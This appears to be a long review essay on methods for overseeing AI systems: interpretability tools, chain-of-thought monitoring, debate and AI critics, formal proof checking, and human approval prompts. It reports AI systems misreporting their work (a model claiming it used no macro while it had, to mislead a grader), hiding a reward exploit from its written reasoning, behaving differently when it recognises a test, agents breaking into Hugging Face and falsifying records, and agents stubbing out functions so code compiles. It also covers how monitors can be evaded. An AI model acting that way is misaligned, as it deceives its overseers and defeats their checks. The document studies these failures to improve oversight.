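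The sparse autoencoder found features for particular biases, including chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The natural language autoencoder found the connection, and sometimes named the Oxford study. However, readings from a later layer of the model missed the connection, and the tool did not help the agent find significantly more of the individual biases. The researchers also changed an earlier grading scheme to credit evidence from inside the model, which was reasonable but tends to favour tools that supply such evidence.

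*AuditBench* (2026) is a broader test in which an AI agent used different sets of tools to investigate 56 language models with various implanted behaviours. Tools for examining the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only prompted the models from outside, especially ones that used other models to generate varied prompts. Some tools that did well in separate tests did not improve the agent's results. A tool can therefore provide useful information that the investigator fails to use well.

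On the benchmark, models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the unwanted behaviour. Marks and colleagues' model learned about its biases from synthetic documents, so success in auditing it may not carry over to harder cases. The benchmark does not settle how useful natural language autoencoders are, because it appeared three months before the paper on them.

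### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes detecting misbehaviour not mentioned in a model's written output and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

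Lindsey gives several reasons. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving workable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. AI systems have misbehaved in ways that affected real people, and finding out why often requires knowing what was happening inside the model when it acted. The team also worries that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. It does not yet consider its tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

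Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, which it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) quotes the team's view that most existing techniques struggle with behaviour involving "large models, complex environments, agentic behaviour and long chains of thought." That covers much of what AI agents do.

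The original plan failed partly because the weights and activations of both companies' models have no labels, which is opacity, and partly because the models have so many parts and interactions. Labels alone would not solve the second problem. Secrecy was not the cause, since each company has always had every weight and activation of its own models.

Some researchers are more hopeful about a complete understanding. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that most neurons in modern models have a job people can understand. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, about 90% of the units examined had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found just 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

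According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside leading models. These claims do not necessarily conflict, because knowing what each neuron responds to is much less than knowing how all the neurons work together. If Cammarata is right, researchers could remove much of the opacity and still face most of the complexity.

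### What written reasoning adds

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. It is in ordinary language, so a person or an automatic monitor can read it without special tools while the model is still working.

Transparency can give valuable early warning. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's report, which Henry quotes, concludes that the company's current system for monitoring chains of thought, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have given the team a long time to stop the agents. However, this is OpenAI's own judgment after the event, and the agents had falsified some of their records.

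However, a chain of thought is text the model writes rather than a record of its computation, and it can leave out what matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in the instructions that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but with it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Descriptions of its activations did mention the reward. When the researchers edited those descriptions to say that even numbers were penalized, and used the edits to steer the model, it gave odd numbers much more often.

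Something similar happened during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model. It had to complete a task without macros, small programs that automate steps. It used one and added a line stating that it had not. It did not explain why in anything it wrote, but the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading the grader.

The most systematic evidence concerns whether models recognise tests. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may not behave well in use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of many Opus 4.6 transcripts and checked whether any of the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test. They found this in 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both about designing tests. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, they found it in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 sets the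 model never wrote that it might be in a test.

The true rate is unknown, because nobody can observe directly whether a model has recognised a test. But the measurements changed as they should, rising when the researchers steered the model towards recognising a test, falling when they steered it away, and tending to fall when they rewrote the prompts to look more like real use.

Chains of thought may become less useful for oversight as models improve, because a model that can do more of the work internally needs to write less of it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

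### Faults that only inspection is likely to reveal

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass every test it recognises, and its written reasoning may not mention the test. The overseer could make the tests more realistic, but would not know whether they were realistic enough. Asking the model whether it was in a test relies on an honest answer, and the question may prompt it to notice clues it had missed. Examining the model's internals avoids both problems with asking, at least in principle. It also lets researchers use steering to weaken the internal signs of recognition and see whether the model still behaves well.

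Inspection can also reveal faults that an overseer would not think to test for. The researchers investigating the Russian answers had no reason to ask whether the model was treating English speakers as Russians, but they saw signs of this in the descriptions and could then look for the cause in the training data.

The case for interpretability is strong because, without it, overseers would have to judge increasingly capable models by what they do and write, and models can learn to adjust both. Even an unreliable tool is useful if it helps overseers decide where to look and they have another way to check what they find.

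### What remains after a successful explanation

Volume remains a problem. A natural language autoencoder can write nearly 500 tokens about one activation, so describing every token of a 1,000-token answer at a single layer could produce almost half a million tokens, as much text as several novels. Researchers therefore read samples, which can miss important passages. In one test, Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer and sometimes wrote that the situation might be a test. Researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each answer of several thousand, so they usually missed this short passage. As a result, the autoencoder revealed the model's recognition of the test less often than reading the answer did.

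Explanations of individual parts can also leave out how the parts interact. When the five customer service agents together exceeded the compensation cap, a perfect account of any one agent's activations would have shown only an ordinary payment. AWS had the same kind of failure even though its code was readable.

Speed is a further limit. The copy that writes the descriptions is as large as the model it describes, and describing every token could mean generating up to 500 times as much text as the model does. That is practical for an investigation after the event, but hard to do for every action of an agent while it works. Monitors that need less computation can run live, but their warnings still have to reach a person or device that can stop the system in time.

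If an engineer at Knight Capital had received a perfect explanation the moment the market opened but needed three minutes to disconnect the router, the firm would still have lost about $31 million.

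## What dividing the work or checking it by machine does and does not repair

Interpretability gives overseers more to read, which helps little when they already have more than they can work through. Other methods address complexity directly. Many are forms of scalable oversight, which helps people judge work too hard or too long for them to judge unaided. An overseer can split the work into smaller pieces, ask an AI system to look for mistakes, or have two AI systems argue. If someone can state exactly what the work should achieve, a computer can sometimes check a proof that the work achieves it.

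### Splitting a task into parts

The Magentic-One agents that looked for the two presidential birthplaces farthest apart left a log of 7,230 words. A user could check their answer without reading the log by splitting the question into three parts: listing the birthplaces, finding the longitude of each, and calculating the largest difference. Each part is easy, and several people or AI systems can work at the same time.

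Larger tasks need several rounds of splitting. If each round splits every piece into ten, six rounds produce a million pieces. Small error rates also compound. If a result depends on 100 parts and each check is right 99% of the time, all 100 checks will be right only about 37% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

Dividing the work is most effective when the parts don't affect one another. In the simulated office with the compensation cap, for example, someone would have had to make checking the total a separate task. Perrow's point about interacting parts applies to the checkers as much as to the system they check.

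### AI critics

A critic is an AI system that looks for faults in a piece of work and explains them. This helps because confirming a fault is often much easier than finding it.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a large-scale use of critics. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, used Anthropic's Claude to translate it into Rust. Whenever one instance of Claude wrote code, at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

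In one case, the new code called a library to close a connection and then immediately freed the connection's memory. The library finishes closing a connection slightly later, so it would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible. Finding the fault required knowing how the library schedules its work, but a programmer could confirm it from the reviewer's short explanation, and the repair took one line.

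A critic model's output is harder to interpret when it reports no flaws, because the critic may have missed some. If the critic is built on the same model as the writer, it may also miss the same errors. The critic is itself a neural network that nobody can fully read, so an overseer who relies on it when it reports no flaws has replaced a complexity problem with an opacity problem.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

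In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed setting two AI systems against each other. The systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, described debate as closely related to iterated amplification, a method that relies on splitting tasks.

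Recursive debate combines the two ideas. One debater splits a question into parts and answers each one. The other picks a part whose answer it disputes, and they repeat this on that part. If each split produces ten parts, six rounds narrow a million pieces to one, and the judge examines only that piece. This works if the second debater can find the part with the wrong answer.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) described how a dishonest debater can make a long argument containing a flaw that neither side can locate. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

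In the standard example, a dishonest debater claims that 8,051 is prime. If it were not prime, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root, about 89.7. The debater therefore splits the claim into three parts: there is no factor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60, and none from 61 to 89. The first two parts are true, but the third is false because 8,051 = 83 × 97. The opponent can find the false part by trying every candidate factor.

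That stops working for a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two large primes. A quick calculation can show that such a number is not prime without revealing its factors, but no published method finds the factors of a well-chosen one in a practical time. Both debaters then know that the claim is false, and neither knows which part is false. If there are a million equally suspicious parts, a guess will be right once in a million times. (Here the judge could do the quick calculation too, but debate is meant for questions where the judge has no such shortcut.)

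If the judge rejected any argument that the opponent insisted had an error somewhere, a dishonest opponent could defeat any long, correct argument by falsely claiming that it had one.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the opponent's task. One debater, the prover, still splits the question into parts. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each part is to be right, instead of having to pick out the wrong one. The prover then has to challenge one of these estimates, and the debate continues on that part.

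In the prime number example, the estimator could give each of the million parts a one-in-a-million chance of containing the factor. These chances add up to one, which is correct for a number with exactly one factor below its square root. The estimator can therefore reject the whole claim while doubting each part only slightly. The prover does not know where the factor is either, so it cannot show that any of the estimates is wrong.

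Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win under their rules with about as much computing power as its opponent. The proof assumes that the problem is stable, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates do not change the final answer. An argument that fails if one step is slightly doubtful may not meet this condition. The theorem is also about idealised debaters, so it does not show how well human judges would do with real ones.

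### When the overseen model outgrows its overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it, and gave every model a separate rating for each role. They used the Elo system from chess:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

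An overseer has a 50% chance of success against a model with an equal rating, and about a 9% chance if its own rating is 400 points lower. Engels and colleagues then fitted curves relating each model's ratings in a game to a rating of its general ability. The last column below gives their estimates, based on those curves, of how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points ahead of the overseer in general ability.

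| Game | The overseer's job | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a hidden killer among the players | Both sides improve, and overseers improve faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | Judges improve, and debaters barely change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector looks for a hidden fault in a program | Both sides improve, and opponents improve faster | 10.0% |
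| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping | Monitors improve, and opponents barely change | 9.4% |

The estimates allow for oversight in steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. If skill at a task rises point for point with general ability, an overseer 400 points behind succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting that gap into two steps of 200 points gives each step a 24% chance, and both succeed only 6% of the time. If the task instead gives overseers a head start of 400 points, one step across the same gap succeeds 50% of the time, while two steps succeed 76% of the time each and 58% together. Adding steps therefore helps only when the task already favours the overseer.

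Debate did best, but a coin toss would pick the right side of a single debate half the time. The debate questions were also fairly short and didn't need the kind of long argument that can hide a flaw. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents won more often mainly because more of their hidden faults worked, and the working faults were no harder to detect. The study used models, such as GPT-4o, that are now far behind the best, and all the overseers were models too. It is better evidence that the choice of task matters than of how often people would succeed at oversight today.

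### Proofs that a computer can check

All these methods still need a person or an AI model to judge whether the work is right. Formal verification replaces much of that judgment with a calculation. Someone writes a statement in a formal language, and a person or an AI system writes a proof in which every step follows by fixed rules from basic assumptions or earlier results. A program then checks each step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic.

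Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, with a built-in checker. The checker works the same way whatever a proof is about, and it does not become less reliable as proofs get longer. Checking a proof too long for anyone to read is therefore mostly a matter of computing time.

People still have to decide what to prove. Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and proves that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list also satisfies this statement. The programmer also needs to state that the output contains the same numbers as the input. The checker cannot detect the omission, because it checks the program only against the statement, not against what the programmer intended.

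A similar gap could have appeared at Amazon Web Services. Its engineers might have proved that every enactor checks that a plan is newer before writing it, which was true on the night of the outage. They would also have needed to prove that the plan is still newer at the moment of writing, and that nothing deletes a plan in use.

### The Navier–Stokes proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether smooth flows in three dimensions always stay smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed at some point. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026), OpenAI announced a proof that smooth flows can blow up, with a written paper and a version in Lean.

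*AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. They found the proof in about 88 hours, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Another AI model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. Human referees can spend months on a difficult proof, so this faster checking is a large gain for the part of oversight that consists of looking for false steps.

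The dispute that followed was about the question. The main equation is:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = *ν*∇²*u* − ∇*p* + *f*

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity (how thick it is) and *f* an outside force such as gravity. Most experts had in mind a fluid with no outside force (*f* = 0). But the official problem statement includes an option that allows a force, and OpenAI's proof uses a specially constructed one to make the fluid blow up.

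Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that the proof unambiguously settles the problem as the institute stated it, but that three mathematicians soon proved the method could never work without a contrived force. The mathematician Luis Silvestre considered the more important problem still unsolved. The checking had not failed, but the official wording was broader than the question most specialists cared about, and specialists were needed to point this out.

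Soon afterwards, on 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof of the more important result, that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. They made heavy use of AI, and this proof too has a Lean version. As Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the proof uses a computer to construct a flow that nearly repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao thought the strategy was broadly clear but the paper needed more work to count as professionally written.

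### Correct proofs that people do not understand

A checked proof can leave people without an explanation. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives mathematicians ideas they can understand and use. Mathematicians used to produce both together, because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first understanding why the result was true. AI systems can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI produced an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not yet a solution. Many mathematicians would use "solution" less strictly, but the distinction is useful for oversight. Someone who knows only that a result is true may be unable to tell what would happen if the conditions changed slightly.

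A paper published alongside a checked proof may not explain that proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and finds places where they differ. For one estimate in the paper, the code proves a weaker statement in a different way. The theorem is still proved, because the Lean proof does not depend on the paper. But the checker has not confirmed the paper's argument, which is the one people will read.

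Sometimes the code does not cover the main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, warns readers to test AI-written code before relying on it. By the post's count, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that the code did so, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it.

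The separation is much greater for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released it on the same day as the second Navier–Stokes proof. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a 265-page guide for human readers, written with the help of several AI models. Two days after the release, the guide still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. The Lean proof has no such gaps, so a computer had confirmed the whole argument while people were still working out how it went.

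### Trusting the checker

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains that they were fully confident in the proof a day after its release because they had applied the four tests from the Xena post.

| Question | How they answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts had already examined it, as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics |
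| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with the one in Mathlib |
| Is every step valid? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof |

Only the first question needs mathematical judgment, and it concerns a short statement and its definitions instead of 17 million lines.

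The answer to the last question depends on the checkers, which are programs and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people using AI found several bugs in Lean's core and in other checkers in 2026. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug to pass off a false proof, although Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked.

Using several checkers helps because they are unlikely to share the same bug. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound. An overseer therefore has good reasons to trust these checkers without following the proofs they check. Running several AI critics or AI judges can also reduce mistakes, but nobody can prove that they will never accept bad work.

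### The port of Bun

Most software has no formal statement of everything it should do, so programmers rely on tests and review. Sumner's rewrite of Bun shows how much these methods can achieve.

Bun consisted of about 535,000 lines in a language called Zig. Many of its crashes came from mistakes in managing memory, and Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes automatically. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the program would need about a year to translate it by hand. In May 2026, with one engineer supervising, up to 64 instances of Claude at a time did it in 11 days. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.)

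Each kind of check caught faults that an earlier one had missed.

| Check | What it established | What got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI reviewers for every change | Many faults came to light before anyone ran the code | About 16,000 compiler errors |
| The Rust compiler | The code followed the language's rules | Functions that did nothing, and code that behaved differently from the original |
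| Bun's existing tests | The new version passed every test on all six platforms | At least 19 faults that the old version did not have |

The do-nothing functions also met a specification but not the intention behind it. Sumner had asked Claude to get every part of the program to compile, and Claude replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

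On one version of Linux there were 60,624 tests, making nearly 1.4 million individual checks, and Sumner confirmed that they were running. Many of the faults they missed came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one place, the program updated a list inside a check meant to catch programming errors. Zig always runs the contents of such a check, while Rust removes the whole check from the version that users get, so the program worked in the version for developers but failed for some users.

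Another fault needed several causes together. Bun keeps long file names in a list that grows in blocks. The translation had left a small temporary value for the block size, which cut the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects reached that limit. The smaller blocks also exposed an old counting error, copied from the Zig code, that the program could not reach before. Rust then stopped the program, whereas the old version on Mac and Linux would have written to the wrong part of memory. A reviewer who compared the counting code with the original would have found that the two matched.

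Sumner read "a lot of the code" beside the original, but not all of it, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences. The final change added just over a million lines. Reading them all at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 175 days. Confidence in the lines no person had read rested on the compiler, the tests and the AI reviewers.

That confidence was reasonable here. Sumner says the known faults are all fixed, the new version also corrects 128 bugs in the old one, and Anthropic's Claude Code has run on it since June. But a translation is unusually well suited to checking by machine, because the old program showed what the new one should do and the tests did not depend on the programming language. Developers of an entirely new system have no original to compare it with.

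### Checking work while a system acts

Checking the work does not give anyone more power over the system doing it. About two minutes into the main stage of the Bun project, instances of Claude that shared the same files began running commands that set aside or discarded unfinished changes, including one another's. The reviewers were there to judge code rather than commands, so Sumner had to stop the damage by changing the instructions to forbid such commands. Some of Bun's tests later used so much memory and disk space that Sumner imposed limits through the operating system, but the machine still crashed several times.

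Delay is also much less of a problem for a proof than for an agent. The 17 hours that OpenAI spent on its Lean version did no harm, because a false proof does nothing while it is being checked. An agent that deletes files or sends payments may finish long before a debate or a proof check does, unless someone makes it wait.

Verifying a system before it runs can reduce the need to intervene. If Knight Capital had proved that its order router could never build up more than $2 million of unwanted shares, nobody would have had to find the fault in 45 minutes. But a proof applies only to the program it describes. A proof about Knight's new code would have held on seven servers but not on the eighth, which was still running the old code.

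## What requiring human approval does and does not repair

A permission prompt is the most direct remedy for autonomy. Before an agent runs a command, it shows the command to a person and does nothing until the person allows it. This is level 5 on the ten-level scale, and it lets a slow overseer prevent as much as a quick one. If Knight Capital's router had needed permission for every trade, the first bad trade could have waited all day while the engineers read the code. (At nearly 1,500 trades a second, nobody could have approved the good ones either.)

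An approval prompt lets the overseer stop an action, but it may not explain what the action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the prompt told the user too little. Prompts usually show a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever that script contains. In 80 of the reports, no one reviewed the agent's actions before they ran, in some cases because users had switched the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

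People who leave the prompts on vary in how closely they read them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

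### The August 2026 permission-prompt study

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how people responded to permission prompts in a coding study. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

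The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode's automated check, an AI classifier that reviews actions in place of the user. The check stopped 937 (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers stopped 6 that the check had allowed.

| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
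| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 143 commands and the check stopped 937. Together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the check alone. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the check also stopped, but only 5% of those it missed. If they had been equally likely to stop a command whether or not the check stopped it, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands the check missed, instead of 6. The commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people to catch too, which makes a person a weaker backup than one would expect from the overall figures.

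A second human reviewer would not have helped much. Two reviewers who each stop 13.6% of dangerous commands and make mistakes independently would together stop about 25%.

The testers also did worse as their sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Part of this drop may come from differences between testers, since people who approve everything quickly may answer more prompts. Fatigue can't fully explain why testers missed dangerous commands, because they approved about five in six even early in a session.

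### Why the testers missed the commands

The most likely explanation is that the testers were not paying attention. Opacity, complexity and autonomy all seem to be poor explanations, because the command was on the screen, the tester had only one command to judge, and the agent was waiting for an answer. The effects of some commands may have been hidden, as with "setup.py", but Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous. More time or authority would not obviously have helped.

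Developers who review an agent's code carefully often still approve its actions, such as running commands, without close review, so doing this does not mean that a developer is careless. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers the figure was 67%, which is not a significant difference.

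Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show what caused the difference.

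Attention is hard to maintain, probably because reading each prompt takes effort and almost always leads to the same decision. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a person who approves everything without reading it makes the right decision 99.9% of the time, and may work for weeks before anything goes wrong.

Researchers studying automation found this problem long before there were AI agents. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, notes in its guidance *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that people become less vigilant when the system they watch rarely makes obvious mistakes. The guidance quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that organisations install automation because it does a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge concluded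 that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Mitchell and colleagues add that people who seldom need to intervene also lose the skill and situational awareness to do it well.

### How far the result applies

The testers had no project of their own at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose company could lose its database. But every tester encountered a dangerous command within one session. Most users probably encounter such commands far less often, which would make them less alert than the testers. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

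Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, also had an interest in the result. It published the study to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. The same article reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of the check on deliberately ambiguous cases, found a much higher miss rate.

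Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This result from real use is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

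People do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the 18 actions it proposed went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of those that exceeded the request.

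That figure is not directly comparable with 13.6%, because people may welcome an action they did not request. For example, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But three conditions in Yan's experiment probably helped too: the prompts described each action in plain language, more than a third of the actions warranted questioning, and people had only 18 decisions to make.

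Reducing the number of prompts was not enough. Another 35 people, some of whom Yan recruited later and outside the random assignment, first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and when the prompts came they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this.

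### Prompts and plans

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The simplest explanation is that a plan is a better size for a person to review. It arrives at a natural pause, it explains what the agent is trying to do, and one decision covers many actions.

Developers' reasons for stepping in support this. Of those Wu and colleagues asked, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A plan shows the direction and the approach, whereas a single command may look reasonable even when the plan behind it is misguided.

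The kind of answer a person can give also matters. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "trivial monitoring" for arrangements in which a person can only stop a process or let it continue. It contrasts this with choosing among several options, and with an exchange in which the person contributes repeatedly. A permission prompt is close to trivial monitoring, but a user who rejects a plan can usually say what to change, so the rejection may be an ordinary part of working out what to do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026), which draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that planning with the agent was one of their main forms of oversight.

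Salerno and colleagues draw a related distinction between refusing an action and refusing an approach. If a user refuses one command to delete a folder, the agent may try another way to delete it, because the user has not said that the folder should stay.

Still, the gap between 3% and 39% doesn't show that people are better at catching dangerous plans than dangerous commands. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Plans may be wrong more often, or people may reject them over matters of taste. Users who ask for a plan may also be more inclined to review things. A fairer comparison would repeat the experiment with the testers, but with a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

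Larger units of work also bring back the problem of complexity. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw work done by agents. They ran tests and inspected the output rather than approving it unread, but failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

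An agent may also depart from the plan a person approved. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, which ignores the gap between plan and execution that Passi and Singh describe. Approving a plan to tidy a database does not help if the agent later deletes a table. Something still has to check that the actions match the plan, and a person reviewing hundreds of prompts is unlikely to do that well.

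### Policies that require a human

Governments adopted human approval as a safeguard well before coding agents existed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies on algorithms that help make official decisions. Some forbid decisions made by an algorithm alone, some stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" human input.

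Green found two flaws in policies that require human oversight of algorithms. First, people mostly cannot do the job the policies give them, because they tend to defer to an algorithm even when it is wrong, and training does not reliably fix this. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency can adopt a tool with known problems on the grounds that an official will catch the mistakes, and when the official fails to, the official takes the blame instead of the agency or the vendor. Green proposes requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

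The first flaw fits the testers' results, even though Green was writing about advice to officials rather than commands on a screen. The proposal also seems right, because Anthropic's experiment shows that it is possible to measure whether approval works. Approval worked far less well than most people who rely on prompts would probably have guessed. Policymakers still rely on the safeguard. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default answer in American policy on government AI.

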